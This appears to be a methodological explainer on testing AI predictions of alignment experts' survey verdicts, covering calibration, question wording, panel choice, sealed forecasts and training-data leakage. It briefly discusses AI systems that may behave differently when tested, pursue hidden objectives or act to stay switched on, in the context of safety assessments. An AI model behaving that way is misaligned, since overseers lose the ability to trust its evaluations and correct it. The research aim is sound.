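# Validating forecasts of expert judgment on alignment questions that lack ground truth

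## What it means to forecast an expert verdict

Forecasting expert judgment means estimating how a group of specialists would answer a question before anyone has asked them. This is especially appealing in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some of the field's central questions have no answer that anyone can look up, measure or prove, so decisions rely on the opinions of the people who have thought hardest about them. Those people are few, and their time is expensive. An AI system shown to forecast their opinions well could stand in for many consultations that would otherwise never take place.

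Suppose a developer's newest model passes all of the developer's honesty tests. The safety team wants to know whether this is good evidence that the next model, trained the same way but far more capable, will also be honest in deployment. Convening forty alignment researchers would take weeks, so a team member asks an AI system how alignment researchers would answer, and it predicts that 70% would say yes. That figure could come from a good model of how researchers reason about test results, or it could be what the system gives for any mildly optimistic claim about safety. The team cannot tell which from the number alone. Waiting for the next model would not help, because its behaviour would be evidence about whether the researchers were right, not about whether the system had predicted their opinion correctly.

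A *verdict* is the answer, or spread of answers, that a stated group of experts gives to a stated question under a stated procedure. The AI system is the *predictor*, and its probabilistic forecast is a *predicted verdict*. The *panel* is the group of experts whose real answers are used to check the forecast. Checking the 70% forecast means comparing predicted verdicts with real ones. How much that comparison can establish depends on the kind of question the team asked.

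### Questions that arguments can move

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question *conceptual* if, roughly, it has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Most of their examples come from philosophy, such as free will and the nature of consciousness. The developer's question also qualifies. Developers cannot measure the successor by measuring the present model, and researchers disagree about which observations would count as evidence. But if someone points out that a more capable model might recognise when it is being tested, people on both sides will grant that this matters.

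Each property excludes some questions. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer may take decades to establish, but toxicologists broadly agree on how to find out. The Riemann hypothesis was still open when Cooper and colleagues wrote, but mathematicians had never disputed that a proof would settle it. Neither question is conceptual, because experts agree on how to resolve it. Questions of pure taste, such as whether red is the best colour, are also excluded. They have no accessible answer, but nobody expects debate to improve on the first reply.

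Alignment also has many empirical questions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. Researchers can test whether a training method lowers one of those failure rates by running it, so polling experts would waste their time. The same paper acknowledges that its evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in deployment. How good those proxies are is a conceptual question, and most practical safety questions mix the empirical and the conceptual in this way. Anyone validating predicted verdicts should first separate the two parts and send the expert panel only the questions that an experiment cannot answer.

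*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety decisions will depend heavily on such questions, which would mean the field cannot leave them to slow debate. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research and each generation of agents supplies the evidence that the next is safe. The final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not pursuing a hidden objective. Some of the work behind this assessment is crisp, meaning that it has clear criteria on which experts agree, such as whether a proof holds. Other tasks are fuzzy, and the dangerous ones are those where human judgment about the output is systematically flawed.

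Their argument depends most on two of these dangerous tasks: judging what results on proxies imply about the property researchers care about, and combining pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. Suppose ten papers each give some reason to think that the next agent is safe. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but a far weaker one if they all assume the same theory of how agents behave, and there is no benchmark for checking a researcher's judgment of how much weaker. Later experiments usually expose a bad judgment of this kind in physics, but in alignment it may be exposed by the release of a misaligned system.

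Bowkis and colleagues note that the people assembling a safety assessment may draw on surveys of research staff, and they cite one that Anthropic described in the documentation for its model Claude Opus 4.6. So there is already demand for expert verdicts, and it will grow if agents produce research faster than people can discuss it. Their paper also gives the main reason to be cautious about using forecasts to meet that demand. On hard-to-supervise tasks, human approval does not show that a result is correct, and a predictor that forecast flawed judgments perfectly would reproduce the flaws.

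### A predictor that keeps claims apart from facts

It is easy to ask a present-day language model what researchers would say, but harder to know whether to trust the answer, because developers train such models partly to please their users. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. One of its three intended uses was to help people build more advanced AI safely. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is now building the system. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). For now, any check on predicted verdicts has to use a language model as the predictor.

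The core of the design in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In the paper's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. Language models also compute probabilities, but of which words come next, and a false sentence can be a very likely continuation of a text.

The design is relevant to expert opinion because of how it treats its training data. A preparatory step labels every record either as a factual statement, which covers direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven theorems, or as a *communication act*, which records who said what and when. Nearly everything people write is labelled a communication act. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, give the example of Ptolemy, whose claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false,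 although it is true that he wrote it. During training the predictor must also estimate whether the claim inside a communication act is true, so "researchers say X" and "X" get separate probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out what this labelling must achieve and leave the algorithm for later work. They also require training to ignore any effect that a released prediction has on the world.

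Bengio and colleagues want users to ask about the facts, because a query phrased as a communication act would reveal only what a human would say. For a conceptual question, that is still useful, because their accuracy argument may not apply to the question itself. The argument covers only claims that have a determinate truth value, and philosophers dispute whether every ethical or conceptual claim has one. The statement that a certain person asserted the claim has one regardless. For example, if 27 of the 40 researchers on a panel say X when asked, then "most of this panel would say X" is true, even if X later proves to be false, undecidable or confused.

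A second advantage of forecasting expert verdicts is that the panel's answers limit how far the predictor can misinterpret the question, because a predictor that misread it would start to predict those answers incorrectly. Bengio raised the problem of misinterpretation after the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally), when an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He said that the meaning of a statement about something unobserved might drift, inside the system, away from what people mean by it, and that this was impossible to rule out completely.

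A predicted verdict has to concern what the panel would answer, because answers are observable, while Bengio and colleagues class beliefs and intentions as unobservable. Members' answers may differ from their private views, since an employee of an AI company, for example, may have reasons to be tactful. If nobody ever convenes the panel, no observation can show whether the forecast was right. The only way around this is to put a sample of the questions to real experts and treat the predictor's record on that sample as evidence about the rest, which is reasonable only if the sampled questions resemble the others.

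Access to forecasts of expert verdicts could also be a problem. For a public version of Scientist AI, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule against questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Read literally, the rule would also block questions about what an expert alignment researcher would answer, so these forecasts would need an exemption or restricted access.

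### Now, on reflection, and in truth

People who ask for an expert verdict may want to know what experts say now, what they would say after long reflection, or what is true. These can easily differ. A predictor could, without contradiction, give probability 0.9 to "most of this panel would say yes to X today", 0.6 to "most would say yes after a year of work on it" and 0.4 to "X is true". The predictor might have noticed that the usual argument for X is attractive but has a flaw that takes months to find. A survey next week would test the first forecast but would barely test the other two.

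We can check a forecast of what experts think now by asking them, and can partly check a forecast of what they would think after reflection. Cooper and colleagues had raters score 52 short critiques of arguments from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, then discuss their differences for seven or eight hours and revise. They told raters to change a score only for reasons, never merely because others disagreed. Emery Cooper's first scores were on average 0.123 from the group's final average. After Cooper had rechecked most of them, before any discussion or sight of the others' scores, the distance was 0.077. The group's average includes Cooper's own final scores, which makes these distances somewhat smaller. Even so, rechecking scores on one's own seems to account for a fair part of the movement, so what experts say now already depends on how long they have had to think.

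The paper then uses the final average as an approximation of the truth when estimating the best score a model could reach. This is defensible for judging the quality of short critiques, because raters who disagree about a conclusion could still agree on how strong a critique of it is. It would be much harder to defend for a bottom-line question such as the developer's. Eight hours also falls short of the long reflection people have in mind when they wonder what the field would eventually conclude.

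None of these checks can show that the experts' verdict is true without a further argument that experts are reliable on this kind of question, or at least that their mistakes are independent enough for a majority vote to cancel them out. Neither can be assumed, because nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, and forty researchers who have read the same papers can all make the same mistake.

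Bowkis and colleagues point out that we cannot directly measure whether a system's skill carries over from checkable tasks to an uncheckable one, because we cannot grade the uncheckable one. Asking "what would this panel say about X?" instead of "is X true?" gives us an answer we can grade, provided the panel takes the time to judge X. But the grade measures how well the predictor knows the panel, and anyone who reads it as a grade on X is confusing the panel's verdict with the truth about X.

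### Calibration and the Brier score

If the predictor gives 0.7 to "most of the panel will answer yes" and most of the panel answers no, that one miss doesn't show a fault, because forecasts at 0.7 should be wrong about three times in ten. Finding a fault requires a collection of forecasts, which can be checked for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If the predictor is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements it gives 0.7 should turn out true. A small collection is only weak evidence of calibration. Of twenty independent statements given 0.7 by a perfectly calibrated predictor, typically between twelve and sixteen would come true, but twelve would fit a true rate of 60% just as well.

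The usual way to turn forecasts into a single number is the *Brier score*. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the forecast probability, square the difference, and average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always reports 0.5 gets 0.25. Now let the true chance of a yes be 0.7 and compare the expected score of an honest forecaster with that of one who exaggerates to 0.9:

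Reporting 0.7: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
Reporting 0.9: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Reporting the true probability always gives the best (lowest) expected score. If the true probability is p and the report is q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

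Cooper and colleagues describe the same effect as a nuisance. If human ratings were all 0 or 1 and a model matched 80% of them, its squared error would be 0.20 if it answered 0 and 1, and about 0.16 if it hedged to 0.17 and 0.83. They care mainly about whether models rank critiques in the right order, so they don't want the score to reward hedging. For predicted verdicts, that reward is useful, because a safety team acts on the probability itself and overconfidence can mislead it.

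A predictor can be well calibrated and still provide very little information. Suppose 70% of all the statements come true. A predictor that outputs 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another predictor assigns 0.9 to half of the statements and 0.5 to the other half, and 90% of the first half and 50% of the second come true. It is equally well calibrated but has a better score, 0.17, because it separates the statements that are more likely to come true from those that are less likely.

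The developer's 70% is an estimated share of researchers with no indication of how far off it might be, so it is not yet a forecast of this kind. To score it, the team needs probabilities for statements that a panel's answers can make true or false, such as 0.95 for "at least half will answer yes" and 0.7 for "at least 65% will". If 58% of the panel then answers yes, the first forecast has a squared error of 0.0025 and the second 0.49. The 70% figure alone would be off by twelve points, but without a stated uncertainty, nobody could tell whether a miss of that size should count against it.

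## Writing a forecast that a panel can confirm or refute

People can disagree about whether a forecast was right even after the panel has answered. Suppose sixty alignment researchers rate their agreement with the claim that a question-answering AI would still be likely to develop goals of its own if it were never trained on the effects of its answers. This question matters for designs like Scientist AI, whose training should ignore any effect that a released prediction has. On a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the numbers of researchers choosing each point are 6, 15, 9, 21 and 9. The predictor had forecast that most of the panel would agree. The predictor's developers could call the forecast right because 30 people agreed and only 21 disagreed, while a critic could call it wrong because 30 out of 60 is not most.

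To prevent this argument, whoever runs the check has to write down the exact question, the panel, the answer scale, the procedure, the date, and what the predictor is forecasting, all before the predictor makes its forecast. Most of these choices affect the panel's answers, sometimes by a surprising amount.

### The exact question

The best-documented wording effect in this field comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the October 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those contacted. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks,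 the two dates should be close. But the pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks (1,714 respondents) and by 2116 for occupations (774 respondents).

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, already showed the gap. The latest round of the survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, collected answers in December 2024 and still showed it. The figures in the last row of the table below come from a Hungarian news report on that round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). These are all past forecasts, included here only for the gap between their dates.

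| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and the two questions differed in more than the noun. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first may well lead people to give a later date. A specification therefore has to include both the question and whatever respondents read before it.

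The answer format also mattered. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied probabilities. On the task question, those who supplied years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. By contrast, three differently worded questions about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power produced similar results, with 41% to 51% of respondents giving a chance of at least 10%. Nobody has a reliable rule for predicting which changes will matter.

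Wording can also complicate questions much closer to the running example. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One said that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and another said that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Respondents from industry averaged 3.50 on the tool statement and 3.36 on the drives statement, so on average they leaned towards agreeing with both, although the two nearly contradict each other. They may have taken "future" to mean the next few years and "sufficiently advanced" to mean much later, or they may have tended to agree with whatever they read. If the running example's statement said that the AI would *not* develop goals, we could not assume that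 21 people would agree and 30 disagree.

A single word can also split a panel. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on building compassion into AI systems, polled researchers and forum users in 2026. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* included the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. People who agreed tended to mean neglect relative to the moral stakes, while those who disagreed tended to mean relative to ordinary opinion. In an earlier poll, *Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining*, the organisers kept "robust alignment" vague on purpose so that answers would reflect people's views of how hard alignment is. That is reasonable for starting a discussion, but in a test of a predictor, it would mean that two panelists could give the same answer to different questions. In the running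 example, the terms most prone to this problem are "likely" and "goals of its own", so both need definitions.

### Who counts as an alignment expert

AI Impacts invites people who have published in major AI conferences and journals. This *sampling frame*, the list of people a survey draws from, is clear and easy to reproduce, but many of the people on it have given alignment little thought. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. In Field's sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who don't know this idea will find it hard to give an informed answer to the running example.

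Field's results show how much the choice of frame could change a verdict:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

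A panel of safety researchers would firmly reject the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and a panel from industry would mildly accept it. The safety researchers' averages could easily change with a different sample, though. All nine are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that they come from just seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship.

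The panel could be limited to people who know the alignment literature. Field found that 29% of those familiar with instrumental convergence agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest, and suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. But people who find the arguments convincing are also more likely to keep reading and to take jobs in the field, so causation could run the other way. If so, a literature test would favour one answer to the running example before anyone voted. Without the test, many panelists would be meeting the main argument for the first time. Neither choice is neutral, so the forecast should name its sampling frame and the result should use the same name, such as "authors of alignment papers" rather than "experts".

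The mix of schools within a frame can also change the result. Field's respondents fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. If 80% of the "agent" school and 20% of the "tool" school agreed with the running example's statement, a panel with 30 people from each would produce 30 agreements out of 60. A panel with 40 from the "agent" school and 20 from the "tool" school would produce 36, a majority, and reversing those numbers would reduce it to 24, a minority.

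Opinion also varies by employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading AI companies. A sampling frame built from conference papers probably misses many of the company researchers. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks its latest survey under-represents them because their employers publish less and less at those conferences.

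Hand-picking a panel avoids that problem but lets the organiser's interests influence who is chosen. CaML asked 14 named researchers whether, at the margin, work on AI risks of vast suffering matters more than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged +1.2, while voters on the Effective Altruism Forum averaged −1.2. CaML warns that its panel probably cares more about such suffering than the field does. The panel was also small and divided, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the standard error of its average is about 0.86 and the true average could easily be zero. CaML also added clarifications after hearing from the panel, so the forum voters saw a slightly different poll. Larger panels are feasible. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers.

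Even with a good sampling frame, most of the people invited may not reply. Grace and colleagues paid respondents, said little about the topic in the invitation, and found no sign of a large bias from non-response. The organisers of a smaller survey may not be able to check for this bias. Suppose the sixty answers in the running example came from 150 invitations. Agreement among all 150 would be 38% if 30% of the ninety who didn't reply would have agreed, and 62% if 70% of them would have. The forecast should therefore be about the people who answer, since only their answers can confirm or refute it. The predictor should also know how the organisers recruited them.

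### Scale, procedure and date

A five-point scale is quick to use, but its midpoint is ambiguous. CaML could not tell whether people in the middle of its scale had weighed the arguments and found them balanced or just didn't know. In the running example, this affects nine people, enough to decide whether there is a majority. A follow-up question for anyone who picks the midpoint solves the problem, and it can also include "the question is badly put" as an answer. Asking for probabilities instead of agreement would give more detail, but the answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking, with far lower estimates when people saw example odds of rare events.

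Forecasters have to specify whether panelists will answer cold, after reading something, or after discussion. Cold answers are easy to collect and repeat, but a team about to make a major decision may care more about considered ones. Field had respondents read a short passage, usually about the dangers of advanced technology, and their answers barely changed. The reading took under five minutes, though, so this doesn't show that cold and considered answers agree. Cooper and colleagues' raters changed their scores noticeably when they reviewed them. Whoever runs the panel also has to enforce the procedure. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which polled people attending an event, readers asked whether attendees had answered before or after reading the event's memos. The organiser could say only that many had probably answered before.

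The date matters because opinion can move quickly. The task forecast moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, so a prediction that exactly matched the 2022 answer would have been badly wrong about 2023. Specifying a short window for collecting answers limits this problem. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

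### One answer, the majority or the whole spread

A predictor can forecast one panelist's answer, the majority answer or the whole spread of answers. Forecasts about individuals give the most data points, sixty in the running example, but they are hard to get right because the best single guess for everyone, "agree", would be correct for only 21 people. Panelists must also accept having their answers forecast by name. A majority forecast is closest to what a decision-maker wants to know, but it gives only one data point per question, and in this example the result depends on whether a majority is defined as "at least half" or "more than half".

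The full spread of answers (10%, 25%, 15%, 35% and 15%) gives the most information about the group, though scoring it takes more than one Brier score. It should not be reduced to an average, because very different panels can have the same one. The running example averages 3.2, as does a panel in which 48 people choose the midpoint and 12 choose "agree". A safety team would want to know which of these panels it had. If answers are more complicated than points on a scale, the forecast must also specify how to combine them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that AI Impacts' pooled dates depend on judgment calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to merge the curves.

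A forecast share is easy to confuse with a probability. In a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. The average expert's answer was 23%, but the institute's 2025 announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented this as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording in its report. The difference is large, because someone certain that exactly 23% of a panel will choose a scenario is also certain that a majority will not.

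### A specification sheet for the running example

| Item | What the team writes down before the forecast |
|---|---|
| Question | "Developers train an AI system to answer questions better than the best human experts, and never train it on the effects of its answers. It would still be likely to develop goals of its own." *Likely* means a probability above 50%. *Goals of its own* means outcomes it would act to bring about although nobody asked for them. |
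| Panel | Everyone who answers out of 150 people drawn at random from the authors of at least two alignment papers since January 2024, including papers on company websites. Each respondent receives a fee and states their type of employer. With fewer than fifty answers, the check is void. |
| Scale | Five points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Anyone who picks the midpoint then chooses between "arguments balanced", "don't know" and "question badly put". |
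| Procedure | Cold and private. This is the first question on the form, with no reading and no discussion. |
| Date | The predictor's forecast is final on 1 February 2027. The survey runs from 8 to 26 February. |
| Form of forecast | A percentage for each of the five points, and a probability that at least half of those who answer will choose "agree" or "strongly agree". Midpoint answers count in the total. |

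## Testing on expert surveys the predictor has not seen

A specification sheet makes a forecast checkable, but the check is useful only if the predictor has not already seen the answers. A language model trained on a survey's results can repeat them perfectly, so the safety team could not use its score to judge how well it would predict expert answers to a question nobody has asked. The test therefore needs a *held-out survey*, meaning expert answers that the predictor could not have seen in training or in its prompt.

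### Sealing the forecasts

The team can ask a panel new questions, or it can use answers that someone has collected but not yet published. Using existing answers is quicker, but a new survey gives a stronger test because the predictor can finish forecasting before any answers exist. In the running example, the forecast becomes final on 1 February 2027 and the survey opens a week later.

On the day the forecasts become final, the team saves them in a single file with the exact version of the predictor, the full prompt, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. The file also includes forecasts from a few *baselines*, simple methods that a useful predictor must beat, such as repeating the average answer from earlier surveys. The team then runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that would be completely different if even one character in the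 file changed. Publishing the string with a date commits the team to its forecasts without showing them to panelists, whose answers they might influence.

If the sealed file contains little besides one percentage, a panelist could discover the prediction by hashing every likely version until one matched, so the team should add a long random string to the file. A team could also seal ten different files and later open only the most accurate one, so the panel's organiser should accept one hash per predictor and keep a public list of them.

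When the survey closes, the organiser decides which responses to exclude, freezes the data and only then asks for the file. Anyone can hash the file again to confirm it is the original. A script written before the survey then calculates the Brier scores.

### A test on unpublished answers

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from the economics network IZA, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with members of the American public, not with experts. Each respondent read pairs of short life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers built the pairs from 28 story templates and randomly varied income, age at death, hardship at work, good health and year of birth. They collected the human choices in March and April 2025 and analysed 29,748 of them, from 2,907 people. About a year later, before publishing any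 results, they gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4 and told it to answer as an adult American.

Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4's choice and a person's was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, equivalent to about 66% and 68% agreement. So the model predicted a random respondent better than another respondent did. This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time. After adjustment for this noise, GPT-5.4 identified the majority's real preference in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

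The model was less accurate at estimating the size of trade-offs. When it answered directly, it valued a longer life relative to income 44% more than people did, and when it reasoned, 126% more. Reasoning predicted choices best but made this estimate worse, which is a good reason to test the predictor on the same kind of output the team intends to use.

Because the results were unpublished, GPT-5.4 is very unlikely to have learned them in training. The paper's illustration of a choice also leaves out the real story pairs, to keep the test material from ending up online. But the researchers already had the human answers, so the forecast was not recorded before the survey. The model also gave choices rather than probabilities, so the study can't show whether it was calibrated. Life stories are also a very different subject from alignment. Far more has been written about good and bad lives,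 in novels, obituaries and online forums, than about whether question-answering systems develop goals, which only a small community writes about.

### How the answers can leak

*Leakage* occurs when the answers, or close copies of them, reach the predictor before it forecasts. The most obvious cause is a published result in the training data, and the simplest safeguard is to check that the survey came out after the training data ends. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) used a model whose training data ended in April 2023 to predict answers from an American household survey that came out in October 2024. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) added a survey on the 2025 German election because the older surveys in its test might have been in the models' training data.

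Checking that a survey came out after the model's training cutoff is less reassuring when outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Developers of the largest proprietary models typically disclose only a cutoff date, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. In that case, the team can test directly whether the model remembers the results. A commenter on the LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests giving a model only a paper's title and authors, asking for as many details as it can recall, and comparing its answers with guesses from a model trained before the paper appeared. The same test works for surveys if the prompt gives the survey's name and questions and asks for the results. Organisers can also put a unique string of characters on every page of results, a method that *Selecting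 Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes for benchmarks. If the predictor can complete the string, its training data probably included a page of the results.

Suspiciously good forecasts are another sign of leakage. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models on 568 forecasting questions, some of which had resolved as early as 2019. It flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%, which removed 27.1% of the questions. This rule also catches easy questions, and because it removes only questions the models got right, the score on the rest is likely to be too low. Reporting results with and without the flagged questions, as the paper did, at least shows how much they affect the score.

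Blog posts are a harder case, because alignment researchers argue in public and a good predictor should use what they have written. It is legitimate to forecast a panelist's answer from an essay they published in 2025 about whether AI systems develop goals. But if the panelist takes the survey and then posts "here is how I answered and why", the post is a leak for any forecast made afterwards. With borrowed answers, the team should search for posts that panelists wrote between taking the survey and the predictor's cutoff. It can also compare the predictor's accuracy on panelists who have written about the topic and those who haven't. A large gap would suggest that the predictor will do worse on questions nobody has written about, though it would not prove leakage.

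Searching for exact copies of a question misses paraphrases and translations, so someone also has to compare meanings. According to research reviewed in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), paraphrased and translated test items can get past standard filters and still inflate scores. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which built simulated survey respondents from people's earlier answers, left out earlier questions that overlapped in meaning with the test questions, including one that asked how many people in 1,000 would get a disease if the chance was 10%. For a large collection of questions, software can measure the similarity of each pair of texts, and a person can review the closest pairs.

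Related questions are not always a serious problem, though. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) had GPT-4o estimate the correlations between people's answers to different statements. Its estimates correlated with the real values at 0.77 over all pairs of statements, and at 0.72 over only the pairs with dissimilar wording. Much of what the model had learned was how opinions fit together, which is what a predictor of expert opinion needs.

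A predictor that can search the web during the test may find the answers there. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes links that reveal a benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that give away the context of a question, and pages that contain the question and its answer. To catch all three, the team should log every search and every page opened, then repeat the forecasts with search switched off. If the forecasts are final before the survey opens, the predictor cannot find the new answers, but it may still find an older survey with nearly the same question.

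Finally, the team itself can let information about the answers into the prompt, a little each time someone adjusts the prompt, checks the score and keeps the better version. Suppose a team tries twenty unrelated prompts, none of them better than a coin toss, on 92 questions with two possible answers. On average, the best of the twenty will score about 60%. The team can log every scoring run to track how often this could have happened, and check for a drop in accuracy on fresh questions to see how much it inflated the score. To avoid the problem, the team can divide its questions at random into two parts, choose the prompt using one part and test it once on the other.

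Hullman and colleagues explain that memorised questions can be harmless if the team draws its test at random from a complete list of the questions it cares about, since the test then contains memorised questions in the same proportion as the list. Alignment teams can't rely on this, because many of the questions they will care about don't exist yet.

### New people, new questions and new topics

The difficulty of a held-out test depends on how much related material the predictor has seen. The test is easiest when new respondents answer old questions, as in the next round of a survey that keeps its wording, because a predictor can do well by repeating the previous result. New questions on familiar topics are harder, such as whether interpretability tools can detect deception, when the predictor has seen answers to other questions about interpretability. New topics are hardest, because no earlier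 survey answers are closely related. Safety teams will often need forecasts on new topics, since an unfamiliar problem is a common reason to consult experts.

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) measured how much a system's accuracy falls when it predicts answers to questions it was not trained on. Kim and Lee used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972, and trained the system on 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions, each reduced to two options. They used Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to represent each question's text. They hid some of the answers in three ways and had the system predict them. They measured its accuracy for individuals by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no", so 0.5 is chance.

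| Hidden from the system | AUC for individual answers | Predicted share within 5 points of the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers from individual people | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in a given year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

Hiding a year is close to testing new respondents on an old question, because the survey recruits new people for each round. The system clearly beat two established methods of filling in missing answers, which reached AUCs of 0.807 and 0.727. A simple trend line fitted to each question's results in other years did better than the system, missing the real share by 3.0 points on average against the system's 3.8. But a trend line needs at least two years of past results, while the system can work from one. Hiding a question in every year tests a new question on a familiar topic, because Kim and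 Lee chose the hidden questions at random and most related questions stayed in the training data. Only about one prediction in six then came within five points of the real share, and a new topic would presumably have been harder.

The absolute figures are out of date, and larger models did better than smaller ones even within the study. But it still matters that a system can look excellent on old questions and be nearly useless for estimating shares on new ones. Anyone reporting a test should therefore give a separate score for each kind of split and not average them.

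It is hard to test a large language model on a new topic, because nobody can remove a subject from data the model has already been trained on. The team needs topics that arose after the model's training cutoff, such as a new training method or a recent incident. These topics also test whether the predictor can follow a change in expert opinion. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) warns that language models mainly reflect the views in their training text, which may be out of date.

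That text may also have been unrepresentative from the start. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in language technology and compared their views with their guesses about what the field believes. It did so because social media or a few dominant voices can give a false impression of those beliefs. Alignment also has prolific writers, and a predictor may mistake their views for the field's. A good test set includes questions on which the quieter majority might disagree with them. Asking each panelist to guess the panel's overall answer also provides a human baseline to compare the predictor against.

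### How many questions a test needs

The benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) describe in *TASTE* has 92 paired comparisons, in each of which a model has to pick the research proposal that a safety researcher preferred. If a predictor is right with probability p on each of n independent comparisons, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 92 comparisons and a predictor that is guessing, that gives:

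√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052, or about 5 percentage points

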